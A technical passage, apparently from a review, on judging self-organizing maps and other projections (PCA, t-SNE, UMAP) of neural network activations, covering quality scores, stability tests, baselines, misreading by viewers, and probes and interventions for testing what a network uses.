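Topographic error is the share of inputs whose two best-matching units are not neighbours on the grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, random codebook vectors give a topographic error of about 98%. The 324 inner units have eight neighbours each, the 72 edge units have five and the four corner units have three, which makes 2,964 ordered pairs of neighbours. There are 400 × 399 = 159,600 ordered pairs of units in total, so a random second unit is a neighbour of the first 1.9% of the time.

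The chance level for topographic error is 93% on a 10 by 10 grid and 76% on a 5 by 5 grid. On the 20 by 20 grid, the chance level rises to 99% if only the four units directly beside, above and below count as neighbours. Berthier and colleagues warn against comparing topographic errors between rectangular and hexagonal grids for the same reason.

The topographic error can miss large faults because it depends only on each input's two closest units. In a 20 by 20 map whose right half is upside down relative to its left half, only inputs mapped to the two columns along the seam can have their second-closest unit in the wrong place. If the map is otherwise well ordered, its topographic error is at most about 10%, even though similar inputs on either side of the seam can be 19 rows apart.

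*Self-organising maps in the analysis of strains of human abdominal wall* (2023) points out that both errors are lowest when a map overfits, which can happen when it has at least as many units as inputs. Scoring the map on inputs it was not trained on helps reveal overfitting.

### The topographic product

The topographic product compares the order of the units on the grid with their order in the data space. For each unit j, list the other units from nearest to farthest on the grid, then again by the distance between codebook vectors. For the l-th unit in each list, calculate two ratios:

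Q₁(j, l) = codebook distance to the l-th unit in the grid list / codebook distance to the l-th unit in the data list

Q₂(j, l) = grid distance to the l-th unit in the grid list / grid distance to the l-th unit in the data list

Multiply the ratios for the first k places and take a root:

P(j, k) = [Q₁(j, 1) Q₂(j, 1) … Q₁(j, k) Q₂(j, k)]^(1/2k)

The topographic product is the average of ln P(j, k) over all units j and all k.

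In *Quantifying the neighborhood preservation of self-organizing feature maps* (Bauer and Pawelzik, 1992), a score of zero means the map preserves neighbourhoods perfectly, a negative score means the grid has too few dimensions, and a positive score means it has too many. The score is sensitive to large-scale disorder, such as the upside-down half, but not to distortions caused by some regions of the data getting more units than others.

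A disordered map can also give a negative value. Random codebook vectors in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, and on a 20 by 20 grid they give a value of roughly −0.25.

The score also can't distinguish a map that correctly follows a curved sheet of data from one that has folded by mistake, because it uses only the codebook vectors. Forest, Azzag and colleagues (2020) note this weakness in *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps*.

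### When the scores disagree

Narrowing the neighbourhood usually lowers the quantization error, but it can raise the topographic error. For example, suppose six inputs alternate between the two sides of a strip, at (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 0), (3, 2), (4, 0) and (5, 2). A row of six units represents them in that order, one input per unit. In a batch SOM, each codebook vector is the average of the unit's own input and its direct neighbours' inputs, and the neighbours' weight falls as the radius shrinks:

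| Weight of neighbours | Quantization error | Topographic error | Topographic product | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0% | 0 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 33% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | −0.09 | 4.47 |

At a weight of 0.5, the four middle units lie on a straight line along the centre of the strip. At a weight of 0, every unit sits exactly on its input and the row zigzags. A unit's closest other unit is then usually two steps along the row, on the same side of the strip, at a distance of 2, while its direct neighbours are across the strip at 2.24. The topographic product does not detect the problem in the middle row, where two of the inputs have their second-closest unit in the wrong place, because the codebook vectors are still in the right order.

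With a Gaussian neighbourhood, the topographic error starts to rise at a radius just under 0.5 in this example. That fits Kohonen's advice to keep the final radius above about half the grid spacing.

The combined error, which Forest and colleagues include in their survey, is one way to balance the two. It adds the distance from the input to its best-matching unit to the length of the shortest path between that unit and the second-closest one, where each step must go to a neighbour on the grid. Here the straight row has the lower combined error.

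The same conflict appears in real software. On 16,000 points with four coordinates, standard MiniSom had a lower quantization error than torchsom (0.15 versus 0.23) but a much higher topographic error (32% versus 1%). Choosing a map by quantization error alone tends to favor maps that are harder to read.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours on the map are neighbours in the data. For a chosen number of neighbours k, it is

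T(k) = 1 − [2 / (N k (2N − 3k − 1))] Σ (r(i, j) − k)

The sum covers every pair in which j is among the k nearest inputs to i on the map but not in the data. The rank r(i, j) is j's place when all the other inputs are sorted by their distance from i in the data. Such a false neighbour adds little to the sum if its rank is just above k, and more as its rank increases.

Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the data swapped, so it penalises a map for separating points that are neighbours in the data. Forest and colleagues call it neighbourhood preservation.

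In the following example, a row of 16 units represents six inputs with one coordinate each. Five inputs are in the right order, but F, which has the highest value, is on the first unit. With k = 1, the penalties are:

| Input | Value | Unit | Penalty for a false neighbour | Penalty for a missed neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
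| E | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 22 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A's nearest neighbour on the map is F, which is fifth-nearest in the data, so A adds 5 − 1 = 4 to the trustworthiness penalty. A's nearest neighbour in the data is B, which is second-nearest on the map, so A adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the continuity penalty. Over all six points, the penalties sum to 8 for trustworthiness and 5 for continuity. Multiplying each sum by 2/(6 × 1 × 8) = 1/24 and subtracting from 1 gives a trustworthiness of 1 − 8/24 = 0.67 and a continuity of 1 − 5/24 = 0.79.

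These numbers look better than they are, because a random arrangement scores about 0.5 rather than 0. Its expected score is

1 − (N − k)(N − k − 1) / ((N − 1)(2N − 3k − 1))

The expected trustworthiness of a random map is exactly 0.5 for six inputs with k = 1, and close to 0.5 for any large collection with a small k. A score of 0.67 is therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect.

### Inputs that share a unit

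All inputs on the same unit are at distance 0 from each other on the grid, so the map doesn't rank them. If a photograph shares its unit with 124 others, its ten nearest neighbours on the map could be any ten of the 124. A program that picks them by their order in the file will get a different score for the same map than one that picks them by their distance in the data. Forest and colleagues count all the tied inputs and reduce the weight of each penalty accordingly, which at least gives the same score every time.

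A map can also get an excellent trustworthiness score when many items are tied because they share a unit. Suppose 50,000 photographs form 400 well-separated groups of 125, and each group has its own unit. Under Forest and colleagues' rule, trustworthiness for ten neighbours is 0.999. Yet ten photographs picked at random from the same unit as a given photograph would include, on average, fewer than one of its true ten nearest neighbours. The score is high because even the 124th-nearest photograph is close compared with the other 49,875. With only 500 photographs in four such groups, the score would be 0.89.

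It therefore also helps to report the share of true neighbours that the map keeps. The share expected by chance is k/(N − 1) for k neighbours among N items, or 0.02% for ten neighbours among 50,000 photographs.

### Would another run give the same neighbours?

A map can score well and still place two particular inputs together by chance. In *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps*, de Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen test for this with the bootstrap. They draw a random sample the same size as the original collection, with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. They train a map on this sample and repeat both steps 100 times. For any two inputs, they count how often the two land within a chosen number of grid steps of each other. Rotating or mirroring a map doesn't affect this count.

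Only maps whose sample includes both inputs count, about 40 of the 100. Two inputs placed at random are on the same unit or adjacent units 15% of the time on a 7 by 7 grid and 2.1% of the time on a 20 by 20 grid.

de Bodt and colleagues tried the method on 96 countries described by seven figures, such as inflation and population growth, using the 7 by 7 grid. Finland and Ireland were on the same or adjacent units in 92% of the maps, and Namibia and Uruguay in none. Greece and Italy never shared a unit but were within one step 58% of the time. Albania and Ivory Coast were within one step in 17% of the maps, which is about what chance would produce.

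Of the pairs of countries, 82.4% were within one step of each other on the map significantly more or less often than expected by chance. When the researchers counted only countries on exactly the same unit, the share was 4.7%, about what a 5% test flags by accident. The map's neighbourhoods were therefore reliable, but its individual units were not. The 96 countries make 4,560 pairs, so a 5% test would flag about 228 of them even on a random map.

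Results for more than 4,000 abalone shells were much worse. For most pairs, the counts were not clearly different from chance, which de Bodt and colleagues attribute to the lack of well-separated groups in the data. Stability also depends on the number of dimensions. Neighbours were more stable for points on a curved sheet than for points filling a three-dimensional space.

The researchers used the same starting codebook vectors in every run because they had found that changing the sample made more difference than changing the starting vectors. Akinduko and Mirkes's results for spirals and horseshoes suggest that keeping the starting vectors fixed isn't always safe. Varying both and reporting their effects separately is better. Large collections have too many pairs to check them all (50,000 photographs make 1.25 billion), but a random sample of pairs is enough.

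A pattern that appears in every run isn't necessarily meaningful. If text length or a single very active neuron dominates the distances, it will probably dominate them each time.

### Baseline maps

A baseline map shows how much of a pattern would appear without the thing that is supposed to explain it. Three baselines answer different questions:

- **An untrained network.** Give the same inputs to a network of the same design with random weights, and fit a map to its activation vectors in the same way. If the pattern appears there too, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. It could come from the inputs or the network's design.
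- **Random vectors.** Fit a map to random vectors with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as the real activation vectors, but with no clusters. If the borders on this map look as sharp as the real ones, the real ones aren't evidence of clusters.
- **Random groups.** Keep the map and replace the group of interest with many random groups of the same size, as in the test suggested for the French painters. This rules out patterns that come only from chance or from the size of the group.

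Doshi and Konkle's maps of AlexNet passed the first test, but their baseline was a set of random codebook vectors, which is weaker than a map trained on random vectors. Untrained codebook vectors don't vary smoothly across the map, so almost any trained map will look better organised. For the same reason, a topographic error below 98% shows only that training has put the units in some order.

None of the three baselines rules out a confounding factor. For example, if the groups are indoor and outdoor photographs, they could also differ in brightness, and ruling that out requires comparing indoor and outdoor photographs with matched brightness.

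### Checking the claim without the map

The most direct test is to turn the pattern on the map into a claim about distances, then check it in the original space. The map suggests where to look, and its distortions no longer matter:

| Pattern on the map | Claim about distances | Check on the activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The dog region touches the wolf region but not the cat region | Dogs are closer to wolves than to cats | Compare the average distances from dogs to wolves and from dogs to cats |
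| Faces form one patch | A face's nearest neighbours are mostly faces | Count the faces among its ten nearest neighbours, and compare with their share of all photographs |
| Violins appear in two separate patches | There are two different kinds of violin picture | Compare distances within each patch with distances between the patches |

In the last case, if the distances between patches are about as small as those within them, the map has probably folded or torn a single group.

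The check should use inputs that were not used to make the map or suggest the claim. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) uses the term "double-dipped" for data used first in the projection and then in the statistical test. Among many random patterns, some will look striking, and testing them on the same data will tend to confirm them.

New data are enough to test whether two groups are separate if the groups have labels that don't depend on the map, such as "dog" and "wolf", but not if the map itself defines the groups. Suppose activations along some direction follow a single bell curve, and a border on the map cuts it in the middle. The averages of the two halves will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart in both old and new data, although there is only one cluster. The researcher needs to test for a gap instead, for example by checking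 whether fewer new inputs lie near the border than a single bell curve would predict.

Cluster scores need the same caution. The silhouette value compares an input's average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is meant to be high for good clusters, can also be high when there are no real clusters. For example, points spread evenly along a line have an average silhouette of 0.63 if the line is cut in half. A reader can estimate how high a score to expect without real clusters by putting random vectors through the same mapping and clustering.

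### How people misread projections

Even a fairly accurate picture can mislead its readers. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, asked 60 people to draw outlines around clusters in grey scatterplots. The plots came from 12 projection methods and eight data sets. SOMs were not among the methods, but people have to make the same kinds of judgment about them. Precision is the share of the selected points that belonged to the right cluster, and recall is the share of the right cluster that people selected:

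| Task | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Find the cluster that contains a given point | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Find the cluster nearest to a given one | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Find the densest cluster | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The data sets had between three and eight clusters. Someone who saw every cluster perfectly but guessed which was nearest would have a precision of about 0.28, so 0.32 is hardly better than guessing. Guessing which was densest would give about 0.21. The best method for finding the nearest cluster reached only 0.44.

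These errors come partly from the projections and partly from the readers, and the study doesn't separate the two. Its conditions were also favourable, because Xia and colleagues chose data sets whose clusters were visible in at least one projection and tuned the settings with help from people who knew how many clusters there were.

Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues (2003), in *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations*, studied only how readers judge similarity from a display. They showed 44 students displays of points that represented documents, and asked whether document A was more similar to document 1 or to document 2. The students answered on a scale from 1 (document 1 was much more similar) to 9 (document 2 was much more similar), where 5 meant that both were equally similar.

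On average, the students rated the document closer to A as more similar to it. But in three of the six displays where the distances were equal, their ratings differed significantly from 5. The average was 6.7 when A and document 2 seemed to belong to the same cluster of points. It was 4.4 when document 2 was directly above or below A and document 1 was beside it, probably because vertical gaps look longer than horizontal ones.

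*The First Law of Cognitive Geography*, by Fabrikant, Ruocco and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that placing points in drawn regions also changed how similar people judged them to be, whatever the distance between them. This matters for SOMs because researchers often colour regions or draw cluster borders on them. *The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008) adds that the link between closeness and similarity is less obvious to viewers than designers commonly assume.

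A simple precaution is to look at a map before borders are added, and again after rotating it by 90 degrees. An impression that disappears when the map is rotated does not reflect the data.

### What a published map should report

Many papers omit the information readers need for these tests. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used projections. More than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all omitted settings such as the random seed. Some recent work on SOMs reports more. For example, *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* gives the quantization error, the topographic error and the share of units that are not the BMU for any input.

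A published map of a network's activity should come with:

- the network, layer and inputs, and any pooling, centring or rescaling
- the distance measure, grid size and shape, treatment of edges, starting positions, radius schedule, software version and random seed
- the number of inputs per unit and the share of empty units
- the quantization error and the topographic error on new inputs, with the rule for which units count as neighbours
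- trustworthiness and continuity, with the number of neighbours and the treatment of ties
- the same scores for the baseline maps
- the number of runs and resampled data sets, and how often the reported pattern appeared
- the main claim as a statement about distances, with the result of checking it on new activation vectors

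## When is a self-organizing map a better choice than PCA, t-SNE or UMAP?

Researchers today usually plot network activity with principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP rather than a SOM. All three give every input its own point, so they show detail that a grid of shared units hides. A SOM's advantages are that its grid stays fixed and that every unit has a codebook vector people can inspect.

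### What the other methods keep and lose

PCA finds the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and drops everything else. Distances on a PCA plot are therefore either correct or too short. If two groups have a gap between them on the plot, they are at least that far apart in the full space, but groups that overlap on the plot may also be far apart.

t-SNE mainly keeps close neighbours together. For each input i, it divides a total of 1 among the other inputs, giving the largest shares to the nearest:

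p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between inputs i and j in the original space. The program chooses the width σ_i so that every input has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the result to get a similarity P for each pair. On the plot, the similarity Q of two points is proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance). The program moves the points to reduce Σ P ln(P/Q), the relative entropy that d'Aquin used for hit maps. Separating two close neighbours raises this sum much more than putting two unrelated inputs close together. Because the widths adapt to the data, a dense cluster and a sparse one can look much the same.

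UMAP links each input to its nearest neighbours in a graph and then looks for a flat layout that preserves the graph. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, chose it over t-SNE because they consider it better at preserving global structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the loss of global structure among UMAP's common faults, along with a tendency to make all regions look equally dense. Both can be right, since UMAP can preserve global structure better than t-SNE does and still preserve it poorly.

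### A SOM with probabilities

*GTM* (Bishop, Svensén and Williams, 1997) introduced the generative topographic map as an alternative to the SOM. It also has a flat grid, but a smooth function assigns each grid point a position in the data space, which is the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of probability. Training alternates between calculating how likely each grid point is to have produced each input and adjusting the smooth function and the width of the clouds to make the data more probable. The probability of the data never falls from one round to the next, so researchers can use it to compare settings. The method also has no neighbourhood radius to shrink by hand.

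Each input is spread over several grid points, which can reveal when an input is ambiguous. If an input belongs half to one grid point and half to another ten steps away, its average position is halfway between them, where it doesn't belong. Bishop and colleagues recommend plotting both the average and the most likely position, because a large difference between them is a sign that the average may be misleading.

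This advantage may largely disappear for activation vectors. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and the clouds have a variance of 1 per neuron. A typical input is then about 64 from its closest centre. A centre only 0.25% farther away, at 64.16, is about 28,000 times less likely to have produced the input. Nearly every input would therefore belong to a single grid point, as on a SOM.

On 1,000 simulated measurements from an oil pipeline, the generative map took 1,058 seconds and a batch SOM took 1,011, or 305 with a simpler neighbourhood function. The generative map's smooth function guarantees that neighbouring grid points represent similar data. Bishop and colleagues say it guarantees an ordered map, but the sheet that the grid forms in the data space can still fold, so similar data can land far apart on the map.

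### What people can do with the finished map

| | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP | SOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a new input | Fixed formula | Approximation that freezes the old points | Find its best matching unit |
| Vector behind each position | Yes, a point on the plane | None | Yes, a codebook vector |
| Comparing subsets | Same axes | Colour the points of one plot | Hit maps on one grid |
| Individual inputs | Visible | Visible | Hidden if they share a unit |
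| Gaps between groups | Never exaggerated, sometimes hidden | Often exaggerated | Hidden without a U-matrix |
| Repeated runs | Same plot | Can differ | Same with the batch method and a principal-component start |

t-SNE and UMAP position all inputs together, so they have no built-in rule for a new one. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, freeze the finished plot and look for the best place for the new point alone. To check that this is reasonable, they deleted one point and compared the layouts before and after. On four data sets with 1,000 to 5,000 points, the difference was only 3% to 7% of the layout's overall size.

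UMAP plots can vary between runs, which can be a problem. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows UMAP plots of the same data made with the same default settings, where part of one class appears in the middle of another in only one of the plots. A SOM with random starting vectors can vary too, so its advantage here depends on how the researcher chooses those vectors.

### Where the SOM lost

Flexer tested whether k-means followed by Sammon mapping could cluster data and lay it out on a plane better than a SOM. Sammon mapping moves points on a plane until their distances match the original ones as closely as possible. Flexer generated 36 data sets with four or nine round clusters in four, six or eight dimensions, and gave each method one codebook vector per cluster.

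| | SOM | K-means plus Sammon mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of map distances with original distances | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Mean squared quantization error | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with the true clusters (Rand index) | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The Rand index is the share of pairs that a method correctly puts in the same cluster or in different clusters. Random assignment to nine equal clusters would score about 0.80, but both methods scored much higher.

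The grid explains much of the SOM's poor result on distances. A 3 by 3 grid allows only five different distances between units, while nine freely placed points can have 36. People normally use larger maps, so Flexer also tried grids of 400 and 900 units, with four units per data point. The correlation rose to 0.77, but Sammon mapping applied directly to the data reached 0.95.

The SOM also did worse in two earlier comparisons that Flexer summarises. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that it misclassified more points than k-means on 108 artificial problems. Bezdek and Pal found that PCA and Sammon mapping preserved the order of distances much better than the SOM did on seven artificial data sets, and that the SOM got worse rapidly as the number of dimensions grew.

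A better defence is that users of large maps look for clusters in the U-matrix and don't treat steps on the grid as distances. Flexer's correlation uses grid steps and depends heavily on large distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve well either. But anyone who concludes from a hit map that two distant regions must be very different is making the mistake that Flexer measured.

In the closest comparison on network activity, by Krug and colleagues, only the SOM split groups of similar neurons, perhaps because its radius was too small. There seems to be no controlled comparison of SOMs with t-SNE and UMAP on the activation vectors of a recent language model.

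### Exaggerated clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that the strength of clustering in the data cannot be inferred from a t-SNE plot. Adding the same number C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator of the similarity p(j|i) by exp(−C/(2σ_i²)). This factor cancels, so the plot stays the same.

Suppose inputs form two clusters, and inputs in the same cluster are 1 apart while inputs in different clusters are 2 apart. The silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10 and about 10.15, and the silhouette score falls to 0.015. All the inputs are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still produces a plot with the same two clusters.

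This property can also be useful, because independent noise in thousands of neurons adds about the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect ignores it. Other researchers have proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear as clusters on a t-SNE plot. So the plot can correctly show which inputs are closest but still show very little about how much closer they are.

A SOM's picture could mislead in nearly the same way. Adding 99 to every squared distance is like giving each input a large value on a coordinate of its own, where all other inputs are zero. These values shrink almost to zero in a codebook vector that averages many inputs, so every input moves away from all units by nearly the same amount and the best matching units hardly change. In the example, the centres of the two clusters stay 1.73 apart, and a U-matrix would still show a border. But an input's distance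 from its own centre rises from 0.71 to 7.07, so a researcher can see how weak the clusters are by comparing the quantization error with the distances in the U-matrix.

t-SNE is also unstable when the distances between points are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Depending on the changes, both t-SNE and UMAP produced completely different plots. The ten equally different classes, which no flat map can show correctly, are an example of this kind of data.

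### Outliers and added points

t-SNE is a poor tool for finding outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large data set, a finished plot can't separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the point is. In practice the gap was seldom above 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 fraudulent ones, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of them separate.

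A SOM can't show an extreme outlier by its position either, because every input is assigned to a unit. The outlier's distance to that unit does reveal it, and this also works for new inputs.

Points near the middle of the data can damage a t-SNE plot more than outliers do. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their average. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. PCA was unaffected. With embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE plot, but adding 1,100 outliers did no harm. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point.

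A SOM should resist this if each unit averages many inputs, because one more input barely changes the averages. A map with about as many units as inputs could have the same problem as t-SNE, since one unit might end up at the added point and become the closest unit for most inputs.

### Breaks and distances between clusters

Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of break in t-SNE and UMAP plots. In the first, the method pulls overlapping groups apart. When they plotted a ResNet-18 network's features for small photographs, t-SNE put many images with an ambiguous class into neat, separate clusters, which made the network look more certain than it was. In the second, small false clusters appear in arbitrary places. This is more common at a low perplexity, such as 5 instead of 50.

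SOMs also have breaks, because an input's best matching unit changes in jumps even when the input changes gradually. On a well-ordered map these jumps are to a neighbouring unit, but at a fold they can cross the grid. The topographic error helps detect these folds. When groups overlap, the units between them can represent ambiguous inputs, so a SOM is less likely to hide the overlap.

*DRtool* (2025) warns that the sizes and positions of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots are unreliable too. Still, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters on plots that don't preserve them. The same criticism applies to SOMs.

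### From hidden layers to the activation atlas

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) used t-SNE to plot the hidden-layer activations of small image networks. Each plot was scored by the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours that belonged to its class. For 2,000 handwritten digits, chance would give about 10%, but the score was 89% for the raw pixels and 84% for the last hidden layer of an *untrained* network. Training made the classes much more distinct, but a reader who saw only the trained network's plot could easily have credited training with all the clusters.

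*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) came closer to a SOM. The researchers built an atlas of InceptionV1, an image network, from one million photographs. They took the activation vector at one random position in each photograph, arranged the vectors with UMAP and laid a grid over the result. They then averaged the vectors in each cell and generated a picture for each average. The atlas had regions for animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

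The averages serve much the same purpose as codebook vectors, but UMAP's layout determines which vectors are averaged, so a cell may combine vectors that are close only on the plot. To generate the pictures, the researchers multiplied the dot product by cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the direction of the activation vector. This should reduce the exaggeration possible in Doshi and Konkle's pictures.

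Some paths across the atlas look meaningful, such as one from a single person to a crowd. The researchers caution that these paths are smooth on the flat layout but may not be smooth in the original space. The same is true of paths across a SOM, but its codebook vectors make each step easy to measure.

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen argue in *ChannelExplorer* that such averages hide individual images. Their tool shows a scatterplot of individual inputs next to a separate measure of how much the inputs' activations overlap, so users can check one against the other.

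### Plots of language models in 2025 and 2026

Ning and colleagues used UMAP to plot activity from GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, fitting it to 100,000 vectors and then using it to place 500,000 others. The outputs of attention components, which move information between tokens, occupied a different region from the outputs of the feed-forward components. This separation appeared in every repeated run, although in three of the six LLaMa plots they show, a few outliers caused the other points to be compressed into a smaller area.

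The same separation appeared with PCA, which can't create a gap. However, Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors over 64 or 128 texts before drawing the PCA plots, which removes most of the variation between texts. The PCA plots therefore show only that the averages differ, while the UMAP plots show individual vectors. Testing a simple classifier on new vectors would measure how well the two kinds of output separate.

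*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) applies PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to the same data in different languages. The languages form separate clusters in the first and last layers and mix in the middle ones, which the paper attributes to more universal representations of meaning. But mixing on a plot doesn't show that the language information is gone. Holmström and colleagues found that in some layers it was missing only from the dominant components.

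*From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses UMAP to plot hidden states from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. States linked to self-reflection overlap with other states in early layers and separate clearly in the last ones. The paper infers that self-reflection has its own subspace, but the plots can't establish this because directions in a UMAP plot don't correspond to directions in the original space.

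In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) interprets clusters in UMAP plots as regions belonging to particular next tokens, with confident predictions inside the clusters and uncertain ones at the borders. The separate measurements show a weaker pattern than the plots suggest. Across six models, the correlation between a prediction's uncertainty and the lead of its top token was only −0.16 to −0.23, which accounts for 3% to 5% of the variation in ranks. Mabrok also estimates that the last layers have an intrinsic dimension of 11 to 17, far more than the two dimensions of a flat plot.

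Other papers rely less on the plot:

- *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses UMAP's settings by trustworthiness and then tests whether the layouts match people's emotional ratings of words. They did so significantly in 34 layers of a Llama model, 10 of a Mistral model and 41 of a Gemma model.
- *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compares UMAP plots of sentences with separate prediction tests. The embedding model with the most mixed plot also did worse in the tests.
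- *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a pattern that tears into separate curves in the late layers of Qwen3-4B, and identifies the tearing as an artifact. The version of UMAP it uses penalises large movements from one layer's plot to the next.

*Embryology of a Language Model* interprets only large patterns that depend on which points are close together both on the plot and in the original space. This would be a good rule for SOMs too.

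### Which method for which purpose

| Purpose | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Check whether known groups are separate | PCA, then distances in the full space if the groups overlap |
| Browse individual inputs and find small groups | t-SNE or UMAP, with several runs and settings |
| Find outliers | PCA, or distances to a SOM's codebook vectors |
| Compare many subsets, including new inputs, on one layout | SOM |
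| Inspect a typical activation vector for each region | SOM, or k-means if the layout doesn't matter |
| Compare map settings by how well they fit new data | Generative topographic map |
| Preserve distances between cluster centres as well as possible | K-means plus Sammon mapping |

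## Can a map show what the network uses to reach its answer?

A network can represent a property without using it to reach its answer. Suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs, and women and men occupy different regions on a map of one of its layers. Even if the map is perfectly accurate, it doesn't show that the network takes gender into account when it estimates an age.

### Four claims about gender

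| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Women lie together on the map | Hit maps of women and men, compared with those of random groups of the same size |
| Women lie together in the layer | Distances between activation vectors, within each gender and between the two |
| Gender can be read from the layer | A classifier that recognises the gender of new people from their activation vectors |
| The age estimate depends on gender | A change in the estimate when someone alters the gender information and little else |

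For *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018), Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker trained a network of this kind on photographs of actors, in which the women tended to be younger than the men. Women and men were clearly separated on a t-SNE plot of a layer with 4,096 neurons. Since t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, the plot doesn't show how far apart they are in the layer itself.

A classifier could read gender from the layer with 99% accuracy. Alvi and colleagues took the separation on the plot as a sign that the network had learned the bias in its training photographs. But a classifier could also read gender with 99% accuracy from networks they had trained to recognise pose or ancestral origin. All these networks started from the same face-recognition network, and its early layers stayed fixed, so gender was probably readable before anyone trained the network on ages.

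The network's age estimates are better evidence. On test photographs with equal numbers of women and men at each age, it tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. Alvi and colleagues then trained a second version with a penalty for letting a classifier recognise gender in the layer. The relative entropy between the predicted ages of men and women fell from 0.049 to 0.027, while accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.1%. This suggests that the original estimates depended partly on gender. But retraining changed many weights at once, so the result doesn't show which activity in the original network was responsible.

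### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to recognise a property from activation vectors. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, sums the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction an input's activation vector lies.

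A good test uses people absent from the probe's training data, because the probe may otherwise recognise individuals. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that whether a probe can read a group depends on the data as well as the model. In the photographs of actors, a probe could guess gender better than chance by recognising age.

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, link a concept to the network's output. Researchers train a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept, such as photographs of men, from other photographs. They then take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept, and calculate how the output would change with a tiny step in that direction.

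For example, suppose the age estimate rises by 0.5 years per unit of activation in neuron A and by 2 years per unit in neuron B. If the concept direction is (0.8, 0.6), the estimate rises by 1.6 years per unit along that direction (0.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6). The usual score is the share of inputs for which this rate is positive. Researchers compare it with the scores of directions trained on random groups. The rate applies only to tiny steps, so it may be wrong for a change as large as the typical difference between men and women.

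d'Aquin presents the SOM as an alternative that is better suited to visual exploration, but hit maps have no such link to the output.

### Changing the activations

An intervention changes an activation vector partway through the network and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. One kind removes a direction. If h is the activation vector and w is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

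h′ = h − (h · w) w

With h = (5, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3.8. Subtracting 3.8w from h gives h′ = (2.72, −2.04), whose dot product with w is zero. Steering instead adds a multiple of w, for example so that later layers process a photograph as more "male". Patching copies part of the activity from one input into the calculation for another. Researchers can also set neurons to zero, as Nordfors did.

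Any large enough disturbance will change a network's output, so it helps to make equally large changes in random directions and to check that the output still makes sense.

If removing a direction has no effect, the network may still use the property, because other directions can carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes cases where removing a probe's direction changed the model's behaviour but did not erase the property.

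Removing a direction can also affect the output for more than one reason. If removing the gender direction makes age estimates worse, the network may have relied on gender, or the direction may overlap with real signs of age, such as thinning hair.

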